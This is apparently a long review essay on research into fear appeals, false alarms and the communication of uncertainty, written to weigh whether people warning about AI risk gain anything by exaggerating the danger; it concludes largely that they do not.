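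Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found a quite different pattern when they tried to persuade women to exercise. Their threatening message worked best with no efficacy information (1.42). It had no benefit when they added only a self-efficacy statement (−0.11), but it worked well when they added a response efficacy statement (0.75) or both (1.22). Each figure comes from only 40 women, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

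### High fear against moderate fear

Most of this evidence compares a frightening message with a mild one, a neutral one or no message. But an advocate tempted to exaggerate wants to know whether claiming a 50% chance of catastrophe would work better than claiming a 10% chance, which is already frightening.

To test whether a very frightening message works better than a moderate one, researchers need at least three levels of fear in the same experiment, because what one team calls moderate another might call mild. Only 21 of the 248 samples had three levels. They included 1,559 people who saw the most frightening message and 1,626 who saw the moderate one. The average d was −0.05, so the most frightening message did very slightly worse than the moderate one.

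The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24. At the low end, about 37 in 100 people who saw the most frightening message would score above the moderate group's average. At the high end, about 59 in 100 would. The experiments found no gain from adding fear, but a modest gain or a modest loss is still possible.

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that once a message depicts moderate fear, adding more neither helps nor does harm, but their data cannot establish this. A gain of 0.24 would be almost as large as the average effect of fear appeals in the meta-analysis. Even a gain of 0.1, which would have been too small to detect with these samples, might matter in a close vote.

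The average also depends heavily on one result. In a 1965 experiment by Leventhal and colleagues, the more frightening message did worse by a d of 2.58 in a group of 59 people who had already been vaccinated, an implausibly large effect. The simple average of the 21 results is −0.06 with that group and +0.06 without it. Of the other 20 results, nine favour high fear, nine favour moderate fear and two show no difference.

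The results don't follow Witte's model closely either. In an experiment by Chu (1966), extra fear increased behaviour change most in the low-efficacy group (1.06), where the model predicts the worst result. It also increased change in the high-efficacy group (0.36) but slightly reduced it in the medium-efficacy group (−0.18).

Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest two explanations for why "high fear" messages worked no better on average than moderate ones. Fear may stop helping beyond a certain point, or the "high fear" messages may not have frightened people any more. If the second explanation is right, we don't know what would happen if an advocate did frighten her audience more.

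An advocate who exaggerates the risk, saying 50% instead of 10%, has no experimental evidence that the extra fear will win people over, and her critics have no good evidence that it usually repels people.

### Six strict experiments

Some defenders of the strong version of the efficacy hypothesis think most fear appeal experiments can't test it. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they thought or intended. Such an experiment needs four groups, so that researchers can see how a more threatening message affects people with low efficacy and, separately, people with high efficacy.

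Only six studies qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no significant effect when it was low. Raising efficacy had a large effect when the threat was high (d = 0.71) and none when it was low. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

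This seems to conflict with the average of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement, but the two analyses compare different things. A message that doesn't mention efficacy leaves people with their existing confidence, but in many experiments the low-efficacy group heard that the action was difficult or ineffective. One team, for example, told some women that breast self-examination was hard to do and less effective at detecting cancer. A warning might well help people who have heard nothing about efficacy but fail with people who have just heard that the remedy doesn't work.

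The six strict experiments give better evidence about cause and effect, but so few studies can easily miss a small benefit. The larger review is less likely to miss one, but it combines results for behaviour with results for attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change.

### The dispute of 2018

Public health organisations are also divided. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. The academic argument resumed in 2017, when Kok, Peters and colleagues published *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*. They argued that fear changes behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances", that the existing evidence doesn't support fear appeals, and that health psychologists were helping to sustain a mistaken belief. They wanted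 randomised experiments that compared threatening and non-threatening messages at both high and low efficacy and measured behaviour.

Seven commentaries followed. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), Malouff accepts that experiments are good for establishing causes, that behaviour is the most important outcome, and that people with more self-efficacy are more likely to change. But he disagrees with Kok and his colleagues about how researchers can show causation and about how much self-efficacy smokers have. The second disagreement is central because the case against frightening pictures on cigarette packets depends on smokers doubting that they can quit. Malouff also thinks that Kok and his colleagues neglect prevention, since a warning that does nothing for heavy smokers might still discourage teenagers from starting.

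By 2018, when Peters, Ruiter and colleagues replied to all seven commentaries in *Towards consensus on fear appeals*, the two sides had come to agree that threatening messages have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something else in the campaign raises their efficacy. They still disagreed about whether such messages merely fail or do harm. Peters and his co-authors also doubted that a lack of fear was the main reason people smoke, so they wanted researchers to find the strongest causes of a behaviour before choosing a message.

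Both sides of this dispute would tell an AI risk advocate with five minutes of airtime to spend some of it on what listeners can do and why it would help. Neither side has shown that she would gain by using the time to make the danger sound worse.

### What should an efficacy statement say?

Researchers have also disagreed about which kind of efficacy matters more. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues, 2014) reviewed six meta-analyses and put the most weight on self-efficacy. On this reading, an anti-smoking campaign should above all convince smokers that they can quit.

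Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, came to a different conclusion. They pooled 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, left out attitudes, and coded self-efficacy and response efficacy information separately. One message in the studies called the vaccine the most effective way to prevent tetanus, which concerns response efficacy. Another told computer users that they could easily reduce the risk of a cyber-attack by logging out and choosing better passwords, which mainly concerns self-efficacy.

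Fear appeals had a stronger effect on intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that the recommended action worked. Telling people that they could take the action made no detectable difference. Telling them that the action didn't work also made no detectable difference, although several theorists had expected this to make a frightening message backfire.

Albarracín worked on both this analysis and the 2015 meta-analysis, and the two share most of their experiments, so this one is not an independent check. It also doesn't refute Peters and colleagues, because Bigsby and Albarracín coded what the messages said, and Peters and colleagues care about how capable people feel. The two can differ, since a smoker who has failed to quit four times may not believe a leaflet that tells her she can.

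Raising people's confidence both in themselves and in the recommended action may matter a lot. Bigsby and Albarracín summarise an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and others of attempts to change how people see a risk, not all of them fear appeals. The attempts that raised both kinds of confidence had an average d of 0.98, though only seven studies went into that figure.

In AI policy, the listener's doubts are mostly about response efficacy. Nearly everyone can email a representative, but many people doubt that it would change a vote, or that a law in one country would restrain companies in another. An advocate can answer these doubts with evidence, such as a bill that changed after voters wrote in. But even if her estimate of the risk is honest, she could exaggerate the remedy by saying that a treaty would remove the danger when she believes only that it might reduce it.

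### More recent reviews

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, 42 of them published in 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes and intentions, and made them more likely to look for information or talk about vaccination. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. They showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many had the injection.

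One study can't show that fear never increases vaccination. But the review also found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions, so an advocate should be cautious about surveys in which a frightening message makes people say they are more concerned about AI, because those people may still do nothing about it.

Reactance is the resistance people feel when a message seems to pressure or manipulate them. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) found that messages stressing losses provoked no more reactance than messages stressing gains, so talking about bad outcomes may not be what causes it.

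### Frightening or false

These experiments vary how frightening a message is, but rarely whether it is true. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether each message mentioned death, included an efficacy statement or used pictures, but not whether it was accurate. So even a large benefit from high fear would not have shown that advocates gain by inflating their estimates.

An experiment by Smart and Fejer (1974) comes closer. It compared more and less frightening messages about marijuana and about a fictional drug. For marijuana, the more frightening message did no better than the milder one, with a d of −0.05 among non-users and −0.17 among users. For the fictional drug, the more frightening message did better, with a d of 1.66, more than five times the average in the meta-analysis.

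Perhaps people already had opinions about marijuana but had nothing to compare with a warning about a drug that didn't exist. If so, a false alarm may work best when the audience can't check it. Most people know what a chatbot is like, but nobody has experienced superintelligence, so this result gives some support to the view that exaggerating the danger would work.

It is weak support, though. Smart and Fejer's drug was fictional, so the dangers in both the mild and the frightening message were made up, and the study never compared an accurate warning with an exaggerated one. They also measured people's intentions on the same day, which left no time for anyone to discover the truth or hear from a critic. AI risk advocates, by contrast, speak to the same journalists and politicians for years, often with an opponent present.

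### From personal health to public policy

In most of the experiments, the recommended action protects the person who takes it, such as flossing, using condoms or wearing a seat belt. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. Those 13 had an average d of 0.24, close to the overall figure. The interval runs from 0.02 to 0.45, so the true effect could be negligible or larger than the effect of health warnings.

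A smoker who quits improves her own chances of a long life whether or not anyone else quits. Someone who writes to a politician about AI safety gets almost no personal benefit from the letter, because it very probably won't change whether a law passes. Fear for her own safety might still move her to write, but it gives her a weaker reason to act than it gives the smoker.

The people in the experiments also differ from the people advocates most need to persuade. Their average age was about 23, and well over half of the samples consisted of university students. In 194 of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report the timing, researchers measured the outcome the same day people saw the message. A legislator who hears a warning about AI may not vote on a bill until months later, after hearing from companies that oppose it.

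## When do frightening warnings fail or backfire?

On average, frightening messages move people modestly towards the recommended action. That average could arise if warnings helped everyone a little, or if they helped most people but made the rest less likely to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. An advocate who took this at face value might decide that exaggeration is useless at worst.

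Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped their samples by features such as whether the message mentioned death, and found no feature that reliably turned the effect negative, though dozens of the 248 samples had a negative d. They also didn't group samples by whether the audience trusted the speaker or thought the message was exaggerated, which someone tempted to exaggerate would most want to know.

A warning fails if it has no effect, and backfires if people end up further from the recommendation than they would have with no warning or a milder one. Researchers often can't tell which has happened. If the effect size d is −0.2, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.1, the warning may have done harm, done nothing or helped slightly. The evidence for a backfire is good only when the whole interval is below zero.

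### People who think they know better

In Smart and Fejer's 1974 experiment, a more frightening warning worked well when the drug was fictional but not when it was marijuana. If each comparison split people evenly, the 95% interval for the effect size d is about −0.18 to 0.08 for the 856 marijuana non-users, −0.42 to 0.08 for the 249 users and 1.3 to 2.0 for the 194 people who read about the fictional drug. So the extra fear failed with non-users, and either failed or did some harm with users. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the real drug and the fictional one.

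The frightening message didn't move marijuana users or non-users. Users may have compared the warning with their own experience, but that wouldn't explain the result for non-users, who had no such experience. Non-users may have heard the warning before, or they may already have intended to avoid the drug, which left little room for improvement.

The same problem affects a later experiment by Bigsby and Morrow (2022), in *Health Messaging During a Pandemic*. About a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, they showed 224 American adults messages that either did or didn't say that anyone could catch the disease and that it could kill. The threat information made no difference to people's intentions to wear masks or wash their hands. By then people hardly needed this information, and their average intentions were already above 4.3 on a five-point scale.

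These results don't show that people see through exaggeration, because an accurate warning would also have little effect on people who already knew what it said or had already decided to follow the advice. If the fictional drug's novelty explains the large effect, an advocate who exaggerates is relying on her audience being undecided about AI, and her advantage will shrink as more people make up their minds.

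### People who feel manipulated

In *Reactance to Health Warnings Scale*, Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2016) tested whether people resist a warning because they think it exaggerates. They showed an image of a cigarette packet to 1,413 American adults, 597 of them smokers. Most saw a warning with a vivid picture of what smoking can do, and the rest saw the same words without the picture. People then rated statements such as "This warning exaggerates the health effects of smoking" and "This warning is trying to manipulate me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

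The pictures raised the average exaggeration score from 1.81 to 2.05 and the average manipulation score from 2.25 to 2.80. These scores are all below the midpoint of 3, so on average people didn't find the warnings exaggerated or manipulative. But smokers gave higher exaggeration scores than non-smokers (2.26 against 1.84). People who build AI or invest in it may likewise be more likely than others to call a warning exaggerated, whether or not it is.

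Smokers rated the pictorial warnings 0.30 points higher than the text warnings for making them want to quit. Hall and colleagues estimated that this advantage would have been 0.42 points if the pictures hadn't made the warnings seem more exaggerated, and 0.49 if they hadn't made them seem more manipulative. When they analysed five such reactions together, perceived exaggeration still reduced the advantage, by 0.05 points, but perceived manipulation no longer made a detectable difference.

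So these reactions weakened the pictures' effect without making them backfire. Hall and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 37 experiments in which pictorial warnings did better than text warnings on 20 of 25 outcomes, including intentions to quit, even though they provoked more reactance. The estimates for exaggeration and manipulation are less certain than the overall result, because the experiment randomised the pictures but not people's opinions of them. A smoker with no intention of quitting might call the warning exaggerated for that reason. Also, none of the warnings in the study was actually exaggerated.

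The pictures didn't seem more exaggerated to smokers over time. Hall and colleagues put pictorial warnings on the cigarette packets of another 46 smokers for four weeks, and the average score for perceived exaggeration went from 1.79 to 1.70.

Some older experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection varied how credible the speaker was. Fukada (1975) tested a frightening message on four samples of 76 women. When efficacy was low, the message had an effect of 0.58 from a credible source and −0.19 from a less credible one. When efficacy was high, the effects were 0.89 and 0.31. But de Hoog and colleagues (2008) found a slightly larger effect for the less credible source (0.41 against 0.25), with only 30 people in each sample. An advocate known for exaggerating could therefore lose much of her influence, but the evidence is thin.

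People don't seem to resist a message more when they know it is meant to frighten them. In another experiment, published in 1983, Fukada told some women beforehand that the message was meant to arouse fear. Its effect on them was 1.08, compared with 0.99 for women who had no forewarning. The effect was 0.58 for women who were told that the message was meant to persuade them, but with 76 people in each sample, that drop could be due to chance.

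Reactance may also depend more on the listener than on the message. In Bigsby and Morrow's study, people who generally dislike rules were more likely to feel that the message threatened their freedom (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). Including the extra threat information in the message made little difference (0.08). People who felt their freedom was threatened reported more anger and negative thoughts, which were associated with weaker intentions to wear a mask.

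### People who look away

Some people respond to a frightening message by deciding that the danger doesn't apply to them. *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012) describes two experiments that found this, one by Brown and Smith with smokers and the other by Brown and Locker with regular drinkers. In each experiment, everyone read the same facts but saw different pictures. One version of the smoking booklet showed a gangrenous foot and a cancer that surgeons had removed from a jaw, while the milder version had pictures such as a cigarette shaped like a syringe.

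Smokers who saw the distressing pictures rated their own risk of disease lower than those who saw the milder ones did, and thought less of the booklet. The more frightening booklet backfired, leaving them further from the belief it was meant to produce. Among drinkers, the reaction was statistically significant only in those who tended to deny their problems and also had more trouble with alcohol, who were probably the drinkers who most needed the warning.

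These experiments measured what people believed, and a smoker who plays down his risk in a questionnaire may still smoke less. They also seem to conflict with Hall and colleagues' finding that smokers considered gruesome pictures more motivating. One difference is that Hall and colleagues compared the pictures with plain text, whereas Brown and Smith compared them with milder, sometimes joking pictures. An advocate's choice between a sober warning and an inflated one is closer to Brown and Smith's comparison, because both options are warnings.

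There is some evidence of avoidance in behaviour too. Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection includes a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts in which the recommended action was a one-time health check. The more frightening message did worse among 52 smokers (d = −1.57, interval roughly −2.2 to −0.9) and made no difference among 48 non-smokers (d = −0.02). Smokers may have avoided the check because they had more reason to dread the result. The pattern makes sense, but it comes from one small experiment picked out of 248 samples because its result was extreme.

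If there is a general condition under which fear appeals backfire, the best candidate is low efficacy, when people see no remedy. Witte's model predicts avoidance in that case, and a few experiments fit. Self and Rogers (1990) found an effect of −0.55 when efficacy was low and 0.64 when it was high, with 42 people in each sample. Smalec and Klingle (2000) found −0.60 and 1.40, with 22 in each. Both confidence intervals for low efficacy include zero, so neither experiment shows on its own that the message did harm. In the six strict experiments that Peters, Ruiter and Kok pooled, the effect of threat at low efficacy was also negative and, according to *Reactions to threatening health messages*, almost significant.

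Communicators are unlikely to foresee avoidance by imagining how an audience will react. *Reactions to threatening health messages* reports an experiment in which 93 university students looked at the booklets from one of Brown's studies and guessed how the original readers had responded. They correctly expected the gruesome pictures to be more upsetting, but wrongly expected them to raise readers' sense of risk and get better ratings. The researchers then told them the results and explained why people become defensive. A week later, most of the students judged the other pair of booklets, and their predictions had barely improved. An advocate's feeling that a scarier speech would work better is therefore poor evidence that it would.

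### More concern, less action

The largest test of a frightening message about a public problem concerns climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or, as a control, a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention, written in a style they call "doom and gloom", told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

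Afterwards, people rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task for charity, which was to pick out the numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit from pages of 60 numbers. For every page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a tree.

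The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and it worked even on people who doubted climate change. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and it reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. A campaigner who chose messages by how often people shared them would pick this one, and might lose support among the people she most needed to persuade.

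Fear may not explain the drop in tree planting. The interventions that reduced it were also the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of patience. Writing a letter to a future generation and an appeal to work together also reduced it, though neither is especially frightening. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions, not including the doom message, now increased tree planting. They suggest that the doom message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which would fit Witte's model, but they didn't test this.

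Impatience is a less likely explanation for the drop in policy support, since the message didn't reduce support across the whole sample. That makes the drop the better evidence of backfire, but the researchers estimated each person's starting belief from answers given afterwards instead of asking beforehand. Many people had also taken sides on climate change long before the study, so an audience with no settled view of AI might react differently.

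*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports a similarly large experiment, run between April and September 2020 with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Everyone read the same four recommendations, such as wearing a mask and staying at home. Half read that there was "so much to gain" by following them and that they could protect themselves and others. The other half read that there was "so much to lose" by not following them and that they could endanger themselves and others.

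The loss wording raised anxiety from 2.30 to 2.58 on a five-point scale (d = 0.25). Its effect on intentions to follow the advice was 0.03, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07. It made no clear difference to support for government measures or to whether people asked for more information. This is a null result rather than a backfire, and the large sample makes it precise.

Dorison and colleagues' result doesn't show that warnings about COVID-19 were useless, because both groups read one and no group went without a message. Intentions averaged 6.47 out of 7, so they had little room to rise. The wording also differed only slightly between the groups. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, the persuasive effect was about 0.3 times the rise in fear. At that rate, a message that raises anxiety by 0.25 should have a persuasive effect of only about 0.08, just above the top of Dorison and colleagues'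 interval.

Still, the added anxiety is itself a harm. It was nearly one and a half times the difference in anxiety between people who reported personal exposure to the virus and people who didn't. An advocate who frightens people without getting them to act makes their lives slightly worse for no benefit.

### The American anti-drug campaign

Experiments usually show people a message once, whereas real campaigns repeat it for years. According to *The Best Laid Plans*, the US government spent nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which tried to keep young people from starting drugs and to persuade occasional users to quit. The campaign included messages about the personal and social pitfalls of drug use (Scheier, 2010), but it wasn't purely a fear appeal. It also taught teenagers how to refuse drugs and, as Scheier (2011) notes, tried to correct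 exaggerated ideas of how many of their peers used them.

Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) evaluated the federal antidrug media campaign with a national survey that interviewed young people at home four times between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126. Most of their analyses found no effect, but in one round, those who had seen more of the advertisements were later less determined to avoid marijuana. Congress's audit office reviewed the evaluation and found that, overall, exposure had no significant effect on whether young people started using marijuana (quoted in Drug Policy Facts, *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*). But greater exposure went with higher rates of starting in one round and, over the whole campaign, among girls and among children aged about 12 and a half to 13.

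This looks like a serious backfire because it concerns drug use rather than attitudes. But nobody randomly assigned children to see the advertisements, so those who remember more anti-drug advertising may differ in other ways from those who remember less, and the evaluators could adjust only for the differences they had measured. Anyone who examines many rounds and subgroups will also find some bad results by chance.

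If the harm was real, fear may not have caused it. The evaluators' 2006 report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, suggests that the advertisements may have changed how common teenagers thought marijuana use was. A teenager who sees constant warnings about a drug may conclude that everybody is trying it. Warnings about AI could similarly lead people or governments to conclude that all their rivals are racing to build it.

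Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't have detected this kind of backfire in their review, because they included only studies that varied how frightening a message was and had a valid comparison group. Their failure to find a backfire is fairly good evidence about single messages in experiments, but little evidence about years of repetition.

The government later rebranded the campaign as "Above the Influence", which linked avoiding drugs to teenagers' independence and ambitions. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) compared 210 American media markets from 2006 to 2008. Among girls of about 13 or 14, greater exposure was associated with about a third lower odds of recent marijuana use. This is also only a correlation, so it is no stronger than the evidence that the earlier advertisements did harm.

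## What happens to trust when a warning proves too strong?

Most fear appeal experiments end before anyone can find out whether the warning was true, so they can't show how people treat a speaker whose warning proves too strong. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, old climate forecasts and experiments on vaccine announcements. Nearly all of it concerns honest mistakes, and people in these studies never learned that someone had exaggerated a danger on purpose. Learning that would probably anger them more.

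### False alarms

People who hear repeated warnings and then see nothing happen may ignore the next one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* with a game about icy roads. Each night, the player could salt a town's roads for $1,000 in pretend money or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Not salting cost an average of $5,000 times the chance of freezing, so salting was the better choice when that chance was above 20%.

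LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives a fuller account of the experiment. He analysed the decisions of 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. Most of the students got advice from a computer program, which recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student. The 10% program was the alarmist one, because it recommended salt when the risk didn't justify the cost.

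| Threshold for recommending salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students' decisions with those of students who had no advice, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Students trusted the program more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they ignored the 40% program almost completely, perhaps because it missed most of the freezing nights. The alarmist program did worse than the 20% program, with effect sizes of about d = 0.3 for trust and d = 0.5 for compliance. These losses are moderate, and the alarmist program still influenced decisions slightly.

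Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing. They trusted the program more than the other half did (2.74 against 2.49), followed its advice more and made better decisions. But raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30%, which cut false alarms from 29 to 18, had no detectable effect on any of these.

Showing students probabilities had a drawback in an earlier version of the game. When the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, salting was worth the money, but students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They may have thought a one-in-five chance was too low to bother with. An advocate who honestly puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% faces the same problem, because many listeners will hear "probably not" and lose interest.

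*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) came closer to testing exaggeration, because it used forecasts in which the probabilities themselves were inflated. People in the UK played a ten-season game. Each season, they saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection against extreme weather. One group saw forecasts that gave risks of 60% to 85% when the true risks were 15% to 40%. The same forecasts understated the two highest risks. Nobody told the players about these errors, so they could learn about them only from the weather in the game.

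Players who had seen the inflated forecasts paid less for protection when they later received a warning, which is the cry-wolf effect. But this drop was small compared with the effect of the stated probability. Even after a run of false alarms, players paid more when the forecast probability was higher.

This is some of the better evidence for exaggerating, since it suggests that inflated forecasts can still influence people after earlier ones have proved wrong. But the players had no other source of forecasts, and no opponent was pointing out how often the warnings had failed. An AI risk advocate usually has several opponents who would readily point out failed warnings.

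Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues list several studies in which Americans who had experienced more false tornado alarms were less likely to take shelter. They also list a tornado study and a hurricane study that found no clear effect, and two more with mixed results. Most of these studies relied on people's own reports. Places with many false alarms also differ from others in ways that could affect how people respond to a warning, such as how often tornadoes strike.

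LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricane evacuations which found that most people who leave home unnecessarily will leave again next time. He also notes that 40% of residents ignored orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike in 2008, although officials had warned them of "certain death". A warning that could hardly be stronger can therefore still fail with a large part of its audience. This doesn't show that the wording backfired, because nobody knows how many would have stayed after a milder warning.

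### When nothing happens

In the salting game, even the program with the best possible threshold gave 29 false alarms in 45 warnings. A student who ignored its warnings because of those false alarms would have lost money. So knowing whether the bad event happened isn't enough to judge a warning fairly.

Suppose an advocate warns that a new AI model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and no attack follows. If the model could never have helped, the warning was a false alarm. If terrorists used it to design a weapon and failed only because a supplier became suspicious, there was a near miss. If the chance of an attack really was 10% and the advocate said so, she correctly warned of an unlikely event. Newspaper readers would see the same outcome in all three cases.

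Explaining why a warning proved too strong may limit the loss of trust. LeClerc mentions a study of car warning systems in which people who could recognise the cause of a false alarm were more tolerant of it. An advocate who can document how close the terrorists came should therefore lose less trust than one who can only say that the danger was real.

Even if the advocate can document nothing, listeners should treat an honest 10% differently from an inflated 50%. Suppose a listener thinks the advocate, who says 10%, and a critic, who says 1%, are equally likely to be right. Then the danger period passes without a disaster. That outcome had a 90% chance if the advocate was right and a 99% chance if the critic was. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the chance that the advocate was right is now 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or 48%, so the listener has almost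 no reason to trust her less.

If she had said 50% instead, her chance of being right would have fallen to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.99), or 34%. After three separate warnings and three quiet periods, the chance would be 43% for an advocate who always said 10% and 11% for one who always said 50%. Real listeners don't do this arithmetic, and some will mock an advocate for a failed prediction whichever number she used. But she has a good answer to critics of her record only if she didn't exaggerate.

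### Expired climate forecasts

Some environmental campaigners have long attached dates to their warnings. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examined published predictions of climate catastrophe. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers work, they found 79 such predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. Predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones put it an average of 21 years away.

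Rode and Fischbeck single out the biologist Paul Ehrlich and Prince Charles. Ehrlich described some of his predictions of environmental collapse as nearly certain. Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and when the date he had given passed, he set a new one. If his dates were deadlines for action, their passing doesn't prove him wrong, because the collapse could still be coming. But by setting a new deadline, he implied that the first had not been final.

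Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failures like this can undermine trust in climate science, but they measured only whether the predictions failed, not whether trust fell. They also deliberately collected the most extreme predictions, so we can learn little from their sample about climate forecasting in general. Fischbeck says that many results in climate science are solid, and that the trouble often starts when people leap from a climate event, such as a rise in sea level, to its consequences for humanity.

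They also found that predictions which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. An advocate may get more attention if she leaves out her doubts, but fame could also explain the pattern. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions and other people in fewer than half of theirs, and those other people included a prince, who gets newspaper coverage however he phrases his predictions.

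### Words and numbers

The wording of a forecast can affect how people judge the forecaster. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to imagine an erupting volcano. Some read an expert's forecast that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, some read that there was a "20% likelihood", and some read both. Then they learned that the lava had gone that far. The expert lost credibility in every group, but lost most after saying only "unlikely" and least after giving only the number. In two further experiments, about floods and forest fires, a range such as 10% to 30% preserved the expert's credibility as well as a single figure did.

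Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" makes people focus on the event not happening, so people feel misled when it does. The wording didn't affect what people said they would do, such as evacuating or buying insurance.

These results matter more to people who play AI risk down. If a disaster happens, a company spokesman who called it "unlikely" will probably look worse than a colleague who said 20%. An advocate usually has the opposite problem of warning about something that doesn't happen. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that when a "likely" event failed to occur, it made no difference whether the forecaster had used words or numbers. Giving a number has other benefits, but it may not protect an advocate's reputation if the event she warned about doesn't happen.

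### What credibility is worth

An advocate who loses credibility may persuade fewer people with her later warnings. In Fukada's 1975 experiment, the credible source did better by 0.77 without an efficacy statement and by 0.58 with one. De Hoog and colleagues found a small gap in the other direction (−0.16). Tannenbaum and colleagues also include a larger experiment by Umeh (2012), with 134 women in each sample, in which the credible source did better by 0.19.

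Weighted by sample size, these four gaps average about 0.39 in favor of the credible source, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.70. The estimate is rough because there are very few experiments, and two of the gaps come from the same one. All the experiments measured people's reactions on the day they saw the message, so they can't show how much credibility a speaker loses when people discover an exaggeration.

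Still, an advocate can use these figures to judge whether exaggerating is worth the risk. She would be risking an advantage that seems to be about 0.39, while experiments comparing high fear with moderate fear found no detectable gain. Losing even a quarter of that advantage would leave her about 0.1 worse off, and the loss would also affect everything she said about other subjects.

### Admitting uncertainty

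An advocate might accept all this and still exaggerate, because she expects people to stop listening if she admits she isn't sure. Several research teams tested that expectation during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. In one version, the representative said that it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. In the other, the representative said that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" drive infections down. At this stage, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine.

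Both groups then read that the best research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer 40%. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34 for each, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.56). Candour helped even though 40% was below the range the cautious representative had given. But the confident version also promised that restrictions would end, so people may have reacted partly to a broken promise.

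In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns removed that complication. They gave 2,165 UK residents the same estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, either alone or with a range around it. Adding the range didn't make people less willing to be vaccinated. Later, everyone read that the true figure was at the bad end of the range. People who had seen a range for effectiveness were then more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. For safety, the difference was similar but not quite statistically significant. The bad news was mild and lowered willingness by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, so there was little loss for the range to prevent.

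*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase willingness, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. An AI risk advocate who openly says that many experts disagree with her may likewise lose some support for a bill she wants passed now, but people may be readier to believe her later.

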